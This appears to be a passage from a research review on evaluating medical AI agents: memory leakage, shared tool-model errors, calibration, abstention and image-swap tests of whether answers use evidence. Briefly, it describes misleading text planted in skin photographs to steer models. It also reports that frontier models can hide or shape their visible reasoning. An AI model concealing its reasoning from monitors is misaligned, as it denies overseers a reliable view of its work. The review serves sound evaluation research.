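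One published example shows how this could happen. The question is what obstructed the intubation (placement of a breathing tube) of an 85-year-old man. Without memory, the agent sent CheXagent a broad question and got an unusable reply. With memory, it sent a specific question about dental prostheses and foreign bodies and got a helpful reply. Li and colleagues credit the retrieved experience but don't show the record. Another question about the same man would be an obvious source of such a specific hint, though the agent could also have inferred it from the original question.

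Some evidence suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from leakage between questions about the same patient. Those questions differ in type, which lowers the similarity of their tags. More importantly, a memory built only from CheXbench, MIMIC-CXR and SLAKE raised accuracy on ChestAgentBench from 64.0% to 64.7%. Those collections are separate from the Eurorad cases behind ChestAgentBench, so leakage between its questions can't explain that gain. But 0.7 points is only about 18 questions, too few to establish that earlier cases help without leakage.

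Researchers could test this directly by putting all the questions about a case in the same fold and rerunning the cross-validation. This would be easy because the question identifiers seem to begin with the Eurorad case number.

### Notes from confirmed mistakes

*MedExpMem* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids two of these problems. Its agent compares its diagnoses with the true ones and writes notes only about its mistakes, so it doesn't have to guess whether it was right. The study also splits the data by time. The agent learned from 6,228 Eurorad cases published before 2025 and was tested on 227 cases from 2025.

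Each note covers a pair of diseases that the agent confused. It lists the features that distinguish them, gives a rule for choosing between them, and describes the error in the agent's reasoning. For a new case, the software looks for notes that match the diagnoses the agent is considering. In one example, a fetus had a brain malformation and cysts in the kidneys. A note on two syndromes that share these signs listed extra fingers among the features to check. The fetus had none, which pointed to the right syndrome.

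The agent's own notes raised the accuracy of all seven models tested, by 1.7 to 7.0 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.5%. The notes corrected wrong answers in 9.7% of cases and made right answers wrong in 4.8%, or about 22 and 11 patients. With so few patients, the margin of error on the 4.9-point gain is about 5 points. Searching medical articles instead raised the same model's accuracy to 72.4%, about five fewer correct cases than with the notes.

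### Three controls

A sound test of retrieval needs three controls, which take slightly different forms for the two uses:

| Control | Earlier patients as evidence | Memory of tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Split by patient | Keep all of a patient's images either in the store or in the test | Keep all questions about a patient together |
| Random neighbours | Show the same number of random patients | Show the same number of random records |
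| Wrong labels | Keep the similar images but swap their diagnoses | Keep the similar records but swap their scores |

Splitting the data by patient prevents leakage. Retrieving random cases instead of similar ones shows how much of the gain depends on similarity. Zhang and colleagues used a random filter in the same way, to test how much depended on which tool outputs their Checker kept. On the Kaggle wound photos, random examples produced 5.6 points of the 28-point gain. For EATS, random records might help almost as much as similar ones if the agent mainly needs a reminder of which tools tend to be useful.

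Giving the model similar cases with wrong labels shows whether it checks those cases against the image or copies them. Idoko and colleagues' mismatched reports come close to this control, but they changed the patients as well as the findings. Swapping only the labels would separate the two effects. In EATS, exchanging high and low scores would also help explain why self-grading and true answers gave the same accuracy. If the agent still reached about 65%, the memory's usefulness would not depend on the grades.

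## Can disagreement or repeated runs reveal a mistake?

When a tool and the model answer the same question differently, at least one of them is wrong, so an agent could treat disagreement as a warning. It could also run each case several times and look for answers that change. Neither check requires knowing the true diagnosis. But comparing answers misses mistakes that the tool and the model share, and repeating a case misses mistakes the agent makes every time. In recent tests, these two kinds of mistakes made up roughly 40% to 70% of the total.

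### When errors fall on the same patients

Suppose a tool and a VLM each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. A case is faulty if at least one of them is wrong. The share of faulty cases that disagreement reveals depends on how much their errors overlap:

| Overlap | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Faulty cases revealed | Errors among agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
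| Independent errors | 4% | 32% | 89% | 6% |
| Half of the errors shared | 10% | 20% | 67% | 12.5% |
| All errors shared | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

An answer that two runs or two models agree on is much safer than an answer from either one alone if their errors are independent, but their agreement adds nothing if they make all the same errors.

The tool and the VLM in a medical agent can make the same errors. They usually analyze the same image, as the Checker and Solver do in Zhang and colleagues' system, so a misleading image can affect both. The VLM also often reads the tool's output before it answers, so its answer isn't independent of the tool's.

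### An agent that looks for skin cancer

*Coupled or Independent?*, from October 2026, measures how often this happens in an agent that decides whether a photograph of a skin lesion shows cancer. The agent's tool searches 1,609 photographs with known diagnoses for the five most similar, and their majority diagnosis counts as the tool's answer. A VLM then examines the photograph and the retrieved cases and gives the agent's answer. The researchers used 344 test photographs from 206 patients and averaged the results of two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med-7B.

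They added two kinds of fault to the photographs. One was text that contradicted the correct diagnosis, and the other was blur and compression, which lower image quality without suggesting a particular diagnosis. They also compared two ways for the agent to search for similar cases, using either the whole photograph or a crop of the lesion.

Each case belongs to one of five classes:

| Class | Tool | VLM | Do the answers differ? |
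|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | Right | No |
| Tool error | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| VLM error | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| Shared error, same answer | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| Shared error, different answers | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |

In a yes-or-no diagnosis, the last class is always empty. If the patient has cancer, the only wrong answer is "no cancer", so a tool and a VLM that are both wrong must both give it. Disagreement therefore reveals a faulty case only when exactly one of them is wrong. The share it reveals is

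(T + V) / (T + V + B),

where T is the share of all cases in which only the tool is wrong, V the share in which only the VLM is wrong, and B the share in which both are wrong. A cleverer way of comparing the two yes-or-no answers can't raise this limit. The agent would need other evidence.

### Cropping hid more of the errors

These are the results with misleading text. The first two rows are calculated from the published shares.

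| | Cropped before the search | Whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | About 22% | About 19% |
| Exactly one wrong | About 23% | About 46% |
| Both wrong | 55% | 35% |
| Faulty cases that disagreement can reveal | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The 95% intervals for the two limits are 0.23 to 0.36 and 0.50 to 0.64. Cropping kept the text large enough for the search's image encoder to read. Shrinking the whole photograph made the text too small for the encoder, so the search returned the right diagnosis more often, while the VLM still followed the text.

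Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed this difference. On unaltered photographs, the agent's balanced accuracy was 77.2% with cropping and 76.6% without.

Even the 0.57 overstates the share of wrong diagnoses that disagreement would catch, because it also counts cases in which only the tool is wrong and the agent answers correctly. With the whole image, only the VLM was wrong in 38% of cases, and the VLM and the tool were both wrong in 35%. Disagreement would therefore reveal 38 of every 73 wrong final answers, or 52%.

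Some of the shared errors came from the VLM reading the retrieved cases. When the researchers withheld those cases from the VLM, the share with both the tool and the VLM wrong fell from 55% to 38% with cropping, and from 35% to 28% with the whole image. The remaining shared errors probably come from both reading the same altered photograph.

The researchers counted an answer as a confident mistake if it was wrong and the system gave it in at least four of five runs. Misleading text raised the rate of confident mistakes from 6% to 29% for the VLM alone and from 5% to 44% for the agent with cropping, an increase 1.70 times as large. Blur and compression raised the rates to 18% for the VLM alone and 19% for the agent. The agent's increase was 1.17 times as large, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.52, so the study found no clear sign that blur and compression affected the agent more than the VLM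 alone.

The limits of 0.29 and 0.57 therefore apply to an especially difficult fault, which pushes the tool and the VLM towards the same wrong answer. Ordinary errors could overlap less. Asking for a specific diagnosis might also make mistakes easier to detect, because two wrong answers could then differ. With six possible diagnoses, two components that each picked a wrong one at random would disagree 80% of the time. The researchers didn't test this, and a shared fault could still lead both components to the same wrong diagnosis.

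### A second hospital and two small models

The researchers repeated the test on 309 photographs from a hospital in Argentina, while the search still used the original Brazilian store. Both components were wrong in 49% of cases with cropping and 31% with the whole image. This difference of 18 percentage points (interval 9 to 27) is close to the 20 points in the first test, so the effect of cropping isn't confined to one collection.

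It may still be confined to certain models. Both VLMs have about 7 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Those stronger models might be unaffected by the text or detect that it doesn't belong to the lesion. The formula would still hold for them, but the values of T, V and B could be very different.

Adding more models doesn't guarantee independence either. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, gave 169 written radiology questions to 34 language models, first alone and then with an identical report of retrieved evidence. With the report, the average share of models that answered correctly rose from 74% to 81%, and the median share that chose the most popular answer rose from 85% to 97%. Agreement grew around a correct answer on 95 questions, but it grew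 around a wrong answer on 11, which made those mistakes look more certain.

### Two agents with the same average

An agent can also be compared with itself. Suppose two agents both average 80%. Agent A always solves the same 80% of cases and always fails the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any case, independently on each run. After five runs of every case, their results would look like this:

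| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Right in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Right in most runs | 80% | 94% |
| Right in at least one run | 80% | 99.97% |
| Wrong in all five runs | 20% | 0.03% |

The 33% is 0.8⁵. Researchers call the share of cases an agent gets right in all k runs pass^k. Pass^k is stricter than average accuracy, and agent A scores much higher on it than agent B.

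But B's mistakes are easier to find. Across repeated runs, its answers almost always vary on the cases it sometimes gets wrong, and a majority vote corrects most of these mistakes. Repeated runs don't reveal A's mistakes, because A gives the same wrong answer each time.

Real systems are somewhere between the two. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, tested agents that search patient records, without images, to answer questions such as whether doctors followed a guideline. Five systems worked through 148 cases three times:

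| Model | Average accuracy | Right all three times | Same wrong verdict all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 64.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 63.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 59.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 48.0% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 60.8% | 15.5% |

If Opus 4.8 had behaved like agent B, with a 72.7% chance of being right on every case, it would have been right three times in a row in 38% of cases. The actual figure was 64.2%, so its behavior was closer to agent A's. Across the five systems, 48% to 64% of wrong verdicts came from cases in which the system gave the same wrong verdict every time.

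Chatrath and colleagues report figures suggesting that high self-consistency is weak evidence of reliability, although they conclude that it is not evidence of reliability. When all three verdicts matched, they were right in 70% to 82% of cases, depending on the system. When they did not all match, only 36% to 50% of the verdicts were right. A changing verdict is therefore a good reason to have a doctor check the case, but a stable one is still wrong too often to go unchecked.

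### Stable answers on medical images

VLMs can give different answers to the same request. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73.0% over five identical runs, and its best and worst runs differed by 7 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 16% to 37% of 43 video clips, depending on the setup.

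Models can also be consistent across runs but usually wrong. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave several models 50 difficult radiology images three times each. GPT-5's scores were substantially consistent between runs, but its accuracy was 30%, compared with 83% for board-certified radiologists. Much stronger models have appeared since, so we can infer little about current accuracy from the 30%.

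Varying the request can be a better check than repeating it. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) found that presenting the same problem in different styles improved accuracy and reliability more than resampling answers to an unchanged problem. But a model can give the same answer to every version because it makes little use of the image.

*Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested whether models gave the same answers to reworded yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. On one collection, LLaVA-Rad, a radiology VLM, changed its answer to only 1.5% of questions when they were reworded, and it was right 82.6% of the time. About 99% of its answers also stayed the same when the X-ray was removed. Always answering "yes" would have scored 81%. If the model nearly always guessed "yes" without an image, reading the X-rays well would have changed about a fifth of its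 answers to "no". A single unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored that X-ray, since the image may have confirmed its guess.

Comparing only the outcomes can also hide unstable steps. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran agents five times on each task in a simulated patient-record system. At the more random of two settings, Llama 3.1 8B placed at least one order, such as a request for a test or a drug, in 43 of 50 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 22 of those tasks, the benchmark still marked all five runs as failures. This was a small, compressed model, so the rates don't carry over to better agents.

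### Does confidence match accuracy?

An agent could also report how sure it is. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, n is the total, and the other two terms are the group's average confidence and accuracy. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

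Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, measured the calibration of eight open-weight VLMs on questions about medical images. For their main results, they asked each question 20 times and used the agreement between the answers as the model's confidence. Five of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
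| Qwen3-VL 2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.307 |
| InternVL3 8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.204 |
| InternVL3 38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.231 |

All eight models were overconfident, and larger ones were not consistently better calibrated. The Qwen results also show that repeated runs reveal little when a model nearly always gives the same answer.

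A simple correction can bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy. Byun and colleagues used cases with known answers to learn how far to lower each confidence score. For confidence that the models stated in words, this cut the ECE of the mid-sized models from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed-ended questions. But it didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence, so a wrong answer given with high confidence still ranked above a correct answer given with low confidence. A model that is right 65% of the time and always reports 65% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone find its mistakes.

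Confidence helps find mistakes only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. For Qwen3-VL 8B on closed-ended questions, a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one only 55% of the time; chance would be 50%. Adding a signal of whether the answer was grounded in the image raised this to 64%. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related test: replace the image with another real one and check whether confidence falls when the swap makes a correct answer wrong.

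Tools can make calibration better or worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's confidence with and without tools on non-medical questions that it got wrong both ways. On one set of factual questions, training the model to use a search tool raised its average confidence in these wrong answers from 88% to 95%. On one set of mathematics problems, training it to run code lowered the average from 97% to 87%. Running code can expose a mistake, whereas search results can seem to support one. Searching for similar patients may be more like web search than running code, but the study didn't test medical tools.

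In the skin-lesion study, misleading text barely affected the vision-language models' stated confidence. Their confidence remained at 86% with cropping, while the agent's expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.098 to 0.612.

Some newer agents are much better calibrated. Among the 16 systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested on patient records, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest ECE (0.046) and Gemini 3.5 Flash the highest (0.262), although their accuracies were similar (73.9% and 71.9%).

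### When an agent should decline to answer

Abstention means declining to give a diagnosis, usually so that a doctor can decide. It is measured by coverage, which is the share of cases the agent answers, and by the error rate among those answers. The two need to be read together because an agent can lower its error rate by answering only the easiest cases.

Models often answer when they should abstain. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedGemma-4B on 200 skin images with the main lesion covered, and the model still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases. When the prompt told it to describe the image first, it abstained in 72%. The value of this large improvement depends on how often the same prompt makes the model abstain when the lesion is visible.

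Chatrath and colleagues measured both kinds of error in 16 systems. The systems gave a definite verdict in 21% to 55% of cases where the record didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and abstained in 7% to 17% of cases where it did. In one case, the patient had fluid in the abdomen, but nobody had taken the sample needed to confirm or rule out an infection. Thirteen systems still gave a definite verdict, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Twelve of those gave the same wrong verdict, so neither their confidence nor their agreement would have warned a doctor of the mistake.

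Training can make abstention more useful. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), researchers trained MedGemma to give confidence scores that track its chance of being right, and had it abstain when its confidence was low. On OmniMedVQA, it answered about 74 of every 100 cases and got 71 of them right.

The skin-lesion agent shows how shared errors limit abstention. The researchers added a rule that flagged a case if the tool and the VLM disagreed or if the photograph had unusual image statistics. The VLM then answered again without the retrieved cases, and the agent abstained if the new answer varied between runs. With misleading text, this changed the rate of confident mistakes as follows:

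| | No rule | With the rule | Stricter rule, answering 70% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 38% | 16%, answering 82% of cases | 11% |
| Cropped before the search | 44% | 40%, answering 88% of cases | 36% |

The rule worked well with the whole image, where many errors caused disagreement. With cropping, it flagged only 11% of the shared errors, and the image statistics triggered all of those flags. A separate text detector found 87% of the shared errors, but only because the fault was text. For other shared faults, the researchers suggest using evidence from outside the image, such as a record of the photograph's origin or an earlier review by a doctor, but they tested neither.

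## Does a correct answer mean the process was sound?

A correct answer is limited evidence that an agent's process was sound. The agent may have guessed, picked up a clue in the question, or relied on what is usually true of such patients. In recent tests, some models answered more than a third of five-option diagnosis questions correctly without seeing the images. About 15% of the statements in GPT-5's explanations of its correct answers were false.

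### Four outcomes in 100 invented cases

A process is sound if the agent gathers the evidence that the diagnosis needs and its answer follows from that evidence. Suppose experts grade both the answer and the process in 100 invented cases:

| | Sound process | Unsound process | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| Wrong answer | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The agent is 72% accurate, but it reached only 48 of its 72 correct answers soundly, or 67%.

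Some of the 24 unsound correct answers are lucky guesses. Others come from the question's text, for example when it describes a heavy smoker who is losing weight and lists lung cancer as an option. Still others come from prior knowledge, such as which diagnosis is most common at the patient's age. A doctor would also use the patient's history and age, so using them isn't a fault, but the process is unsound if the diagnosis also depends on the image and the agent doesn't use it.

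In the eight cases with a sound process and a wrong answer, a tool has typically failed in a way the agent couldn't detect. For example, a segmenter might draw the heart slightly too wide. If the outline visibly extended into the lung and the agent didn't check it, the case would belong with the 20 in which both the process and the answer are bad.

Separate scores for answers and processes aren't enough to fill in this table. If we knew only that 72 answers were correct and 56 processes were sound, anywhere from 28 to 56 cases could have both, so between 39% and 78% of the correct answers could have been reached soundly. Evaluators need to grade both on the same cases and publish the overlap.

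A correct answer from an unsound process is a concern because the same process may fail on the next patient. In the table, unsound processes gave the right answer in 24 of 44 cases, or 55%. If another hospital's requests contained fewer clues and this rate fell to 25%, the agent's overall accuracy would drop from 72% to 59%, even with the same agent and tools.

A doctor also can't check an answer by following steps that the agent didn't take. If the agent reports that a nodule grew from 6 to 9 mm, the doctor can open both scans and measure it, but if the agent never opened the older scan, the doctor has no measurement to check, however convincing the explanation sounds.

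### A clinician's audit of 144 runs

Ashraf and colleagues had a clinician grade how four models worked through 36 of the tasks in MedCTA, their test of medical agents with general-purpose tools. The clinician gave each run a score of 0, 10, 40, 70 or 100 on each of the benchmark's three reasoning criteria, which are clinical sense, use of the tool outputs and completeness.

| Model | Mean score | Runs averaging at least 70 |
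|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9 | 4 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.5 | 1 of 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9 | 4 of 36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 1 of 36 |
| All | 28.5 | 10 of 144 (6.9%) |

The published results don't include how many of the ten strong runs ended in a correct answer. If the models were right about as often on these 36 tasks as on the full set, about 40 of the 144 answers were correct. Even if all ten strong runs ended in a correct answer, they would account for only about a quarter of the correct answers.

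That limit depends heavily on the cut-off. Forty runs had an average score of at least 40, so with a cut-off of 40, every correct answer could have come from an acceptable process. But under the rubric, a score of 40 for the reasoning steps means they were partly logical with important problems, which is a low standard for a diagnosis. The harness may also not have shown the agents the images, so the low scores don't necessarily reflect how the same models would reason in a better setup.

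The audit also let Ashraf and colleagues test the LLM judge that graded the whole benchmark. The clinician ranked GPT-5.4 first, followed by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B. The judge's average scores put Claude first, followed by GPT-5.4, Qwen and Gemini. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only four models, a random order would match the clinician's at least this closely 21% of the time.

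The judge also gave much lower scores than the clinician, averaging about 15 for these models, although its scores covered all 107 tasks. More importantly, the comparison is between whole models, so it doesn't show whether the judge scores good runs higher than bad ones.

### Grading the findings, the summary and the diagnosis

*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides diagnosis into three stages. The model describes each image, combines the descriptions into a summary of the case, and then chooses among five diagnoses. The benchmark, MedThinkVQA, has 720 test cases with an average of eight images each, taken from Eurorad, the collection also used to build ChestAgentBench. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 57.2% on diagnosis, while clinicians correctly diagnosed 77.1% of a sample of 96 cases.

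The automatic scores for the first two stages are less informative. One measures how much the model's wording overlaps with the experts', from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.15 for its image descriptions and 0.16 for its summaries. The much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 0.14 and 0.16, although it was far less accurate at diagnosis. A correct description can score low because it uses different words from the experts', and changing "left" to "right" barely affects the score.

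Yao and colleagues also tested the stages by replacing the model's work with an expert's. On 200 cases, an expert summary raised GPT-5's accuracy by 42 points, while using text it had written itself lowered its accuracy by 7 to 9.5 points. They conclude that extracting evidence from the images is the main difficulty. The fall in accuracy supports this, but the size of the gain is harder to interpret because an expert summary can contain the diagnosis. In the paper's example, the correct option is situs inversus totalis, a mirror-image arrangement of the organs, and the summary already gives this as what the X-ray suggested.

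The most direct evidence about correct answers comes from GPT-5's explanations. The researchers split them into 6,425 short steps, and GPT-5 judged whether each was true and whether it was critical to the diagnosis:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3,903 | 2,522 |
| False steps | 592 (15%) | 917 (36%) |
| Critical steps | 1,264 | 520 |
| False critical steps | 52 (4%) | 130 (25%) |

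Most of the false steps behind correct answers were not critical, and the 52 critical ones affected at most 52 answers, probably no more than about 15% of those GPT-5 got right. According to this judge, the explanations of correct answers were therefore much sounder than the MedCTA runs. But three quarters of the critical steps behind wrong answers were true, so an explanation can be mostly accurate and still lead to the wrong diagnosis.

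GPT-5 was grading its own explanations here, and it was told to mark a step false only if it was clearly wrong. Both could make its grading too lenient. But it could compare the steps with the experts' findings and discussion, which made its task easier than reading the images.

Two experts checked 202 steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44 of the steps. Yao and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 between the two experts, 0.84 between the judge and one expert, and 0.70 between the judge and the other. If the judge and the second expert each marked about 22% of steps as false, a kappa of 0.70 would mean that they disagreed on about 21 of the 202. The judge is accurate enough to compare large groups of answers, but it is risky to rely on it when deciding whether to trust a single explanation.

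Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3CoTBench*, take a similar approach with 1,079 images from 24 types of examination. They grade whether the model correctly identifies the type of examination, key visual features and main conclusion, and whether its further medical analysis is right. They also measure how much step-by-step reasoning improves the answers, which can't be judged from the quality of the written steps alone.

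### Taking the image away

Evaluators can change the evidence and check how this affects the answer, instead of relying on the written steps. The simplest test is to remove the image.

Before finalising their benchmark, Yao and colleagues gave four language models only the text of 2,859 candidate questions, and the models answered 56% to 61% correctly. The team removed the 1,074 questions that all four got right, and later another 180 that four smaller models could answer after training. Even on the final questions, models did much better than chance without images.

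Two other studies ran the same test. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) used small models, and *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averaged the results of seven VLMs over three sets of yes-or-no questions.

| Study | Model | With images | Without images | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 52.9% | 36.5% | 20% |
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B, thinking mode | 50.6% | 38.8% | 20% |
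| *LiteMedCoT-VL* | Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.9% | 36.5% | 25% |
| Wu and colleagues | Average of seven VLMs | 76.2% | 54.4% | About 50% |

Testing a model without images shows how many questions it can answer correctly without the evidence. The result is a reason to doubt the model's correct answers, but it doesn't show which of them, or what share, the model reached unsoundly. A model might guess when it has no image but examine the image carefully when it has one.

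A model may answer correctly without using the image, even when researchers have chosen the questions by hand to require one. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) used 60 such questions from Italian medical exams. Replacing the images with a blank lowered accuracy by more than 25% for GPT-4o, but by less than 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0. With only 60 questions, small differences between the models could be due to chance.

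A model can also get many diagnoses right by defaulting to one answer. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" when given no image, so it was right about nearly all the healthy patients but missed the disease in nearly all the sick ones.

Removing the image can damage a model's reasoning more than its answers. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), replacing the image with a blank one lowered the accuracy of five models by roughly 25%, while their reasoning scores fell by 30% to 51%. The scores for medical knowledge fell least. The models could still recall general facts about a disease but couldn't connect them to the patient.

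Wu and colleagues found that models also remained confident without the correct image. Their average confidence was 87% with the real image, 79% with no image, and 90% with a random image from the same set of questions. High confidence with a random image may be justified, because a model can correctly read another patient's X-ray and be sure of what it shows, but confidence with no image is harder to defend.

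The same idea can help detect mistakes while a model is in use. Wu and colleagues compared the probability a model gave its answer before and after they removed the image, blacked it out, blurred it or added noise to it. If the probability barely falls, the answer probably doesn't depend on the image. They turned these comparisons into a risk score by fitting a simple statistical model to cases with known answers. A randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one 74% of the time, compared with 62% for the best other method. With the error rate capped at 10%, the models could answer 50% of the questions instead of 31%.

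### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

Removing an image creates an unusual input, and models respond to it in different ways. When Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues replaced X-rays with a photograph of a cat (*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, 2026), Gemma 4 26B usually replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". That is the right response, but it doesn't show how the model reads real X-rays.

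Their main test therefore used real X-rays from other patients. Suppose a model correctly answers that an X-ray shows pneumonia. If the researchers swap in another X-ray with pneumonia, the answer should stay the same. If they swap in one without pneumonia, it should change. They ran both swaps on every question about a finding that the model had originally answered correctly:

| System | Unchanged when it should be | Changed when it should be | Average |
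|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RAD-DINO, image only | 82% | 60% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 54% | 66% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 76% | 54% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 74% | 48% | 61% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 86% | 15% | 51% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 100% | 0% | 50% |

On a subset of 452 questions where the finding was always present, high accuracy was no evidence that a model had used the X-ray. LLaVA-Med, which MedRAX uses as a tool, answered "yes" to every question whatever the X-ray showed, so on this subset it was right every time it gave an answer. A version of MedGemma that can't take images scored 91.8%.

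Gemma 4 kept almost half of its correct answers when a second X-ray should have changed them. It may have used both X-rays and misread the second, so this result doesn't show that half of its original answers were given without using the image. RAD-DINO, a simple classifier built on an image encoder, doesn't use the question's text, yet it kept 40% of the answers it should have changed. Ordinary mistakes in reading X-rays could therefore explain much of the VLMs' failure to change their answers.

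The averages in the last column are the systems' accuracy on the replacement X-rays, half of which show the finding. A test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases would have revealed LLaVA-Med's failure just as well. Swapping the X-rays is most useful for checking existing benchmarks that lack this balance.

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested whether the models used the right part of the X-ray. Radiologists had drawn a box around the finding on each of the 452 X-rays in that subset. Blacking out the box changed 30% of Gemma 4's correct answers, while blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere changed 10%. For Qwen3-VL 32B, the figures were 18% and 14%, so hiding the finding had only slightly more effect than hiding another area.

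An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the disease, though. RAD-DINO was the most accurate of the systems, yet blacking out the box changed only 6% of its correct answers. A disease can leave signs outside the box, and in 176 of the 452 questions the finding had more than one box, but the researchers covered only one.

### Altering a tool output or deleting a step

With an agent, evaluators can also change what happens between the image and the answer. In the earlier example of a lung nodule, the agent has to measure the nodule on the new scan, fetch last year's scan and compare the two. Suppose it correctly answers that the nodule has grown from 6 to 9 mm. An evaluator could then run these tests:

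| Change | What a sound agent does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Remove both scans and their measurements | Declines to answer | Still reports growth |
| Use another patient's scans, with a stable nodule | Reports no growth | Still reports growth |
| Change last year's measurement from 6 to 9 mm | Reports no growth, or notices that the scan doesn't match | Reports growth without mentioning the new value |
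| Delete last year's scan and measurement from the record | Fetches the scan again or declines to answer | Still reports growth |

Changing a tool's output is the hardest of these tests to interpret. If the agent follows the false value, it has used the evidence but missed the tool's mistake. If it keeps its answer, it may have checked the scan, or it may be ignoring its tools, as Claude Opus 5 mostly seemed to do in the test with false radiology findings. Replacing the whole case avoids this problem because the scan and the measurement still agree, so the right answer is clear.

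Deleting a step can also mislead the evaluator if the agent has the same evidence from two sources. Suppose both a measuring tool and an earlier radiologist's report give last year's size as 6 mm. Deleting only one should leave the answer unchanged, even if the agent relied on both. The evaluator has to delete both before concluding that last year's size made no difference.

A related test is to remove a tool from the start. When Chen and colleagues took away the measuring tool, Qwen3.5-9B lost its gains on medical reasoning, which means that many of its correct answers had depended on measurements.

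All these tests measure whether the answer depends on the evidence, but an answer can depend on the wrong part of it. Some image classifiers recognise the marks a particular scanner leaves on its images, and those marks can be associated with a disease if one hospital uses that scanner for its sickest patients. Swapping the whole image would also swap the marks, so the answer would change as expected even if it depended on them instead of on signs of disease.

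### What the written reasoning leaves out

Reading the agent's explanation is much easier than running these tests, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. A model can write a plausible explanation after choosing an answer for other reasons. Reasoning that it writes before answering can influence the answer, but the answer doesn't have to follow from it. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to do so.

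A correct answer can come with a visibly flawed explanation. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4V, a 2023 model, in which more than a third of the correct answers to medical image challenges came with flawed reasoning, most often because the model had misinterpreted the image. Either the flaw didn't affect the answer, or the answer came from something the explanation left out.

An agent can also write a fluent explanation with no evidence to support it. One MedCTA task is to compare the kidneys of normal mouse embryos with those of embryos that lack a particular gene. GPT-5.4 called no tools and wrote that the mutant kidneys were smaller and less branched. According to the reference answer, they were larger and more branched.

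A judge that reads only the trajectory can miss such errors. MedCTA instructed its judge to grade only what was in the trajectory, and its criterion for clinical faithfulness was mainly whether the steps followed logically. A trajectory with an invented finding could score well on that criterion if the conclusion followed logically from the finding.

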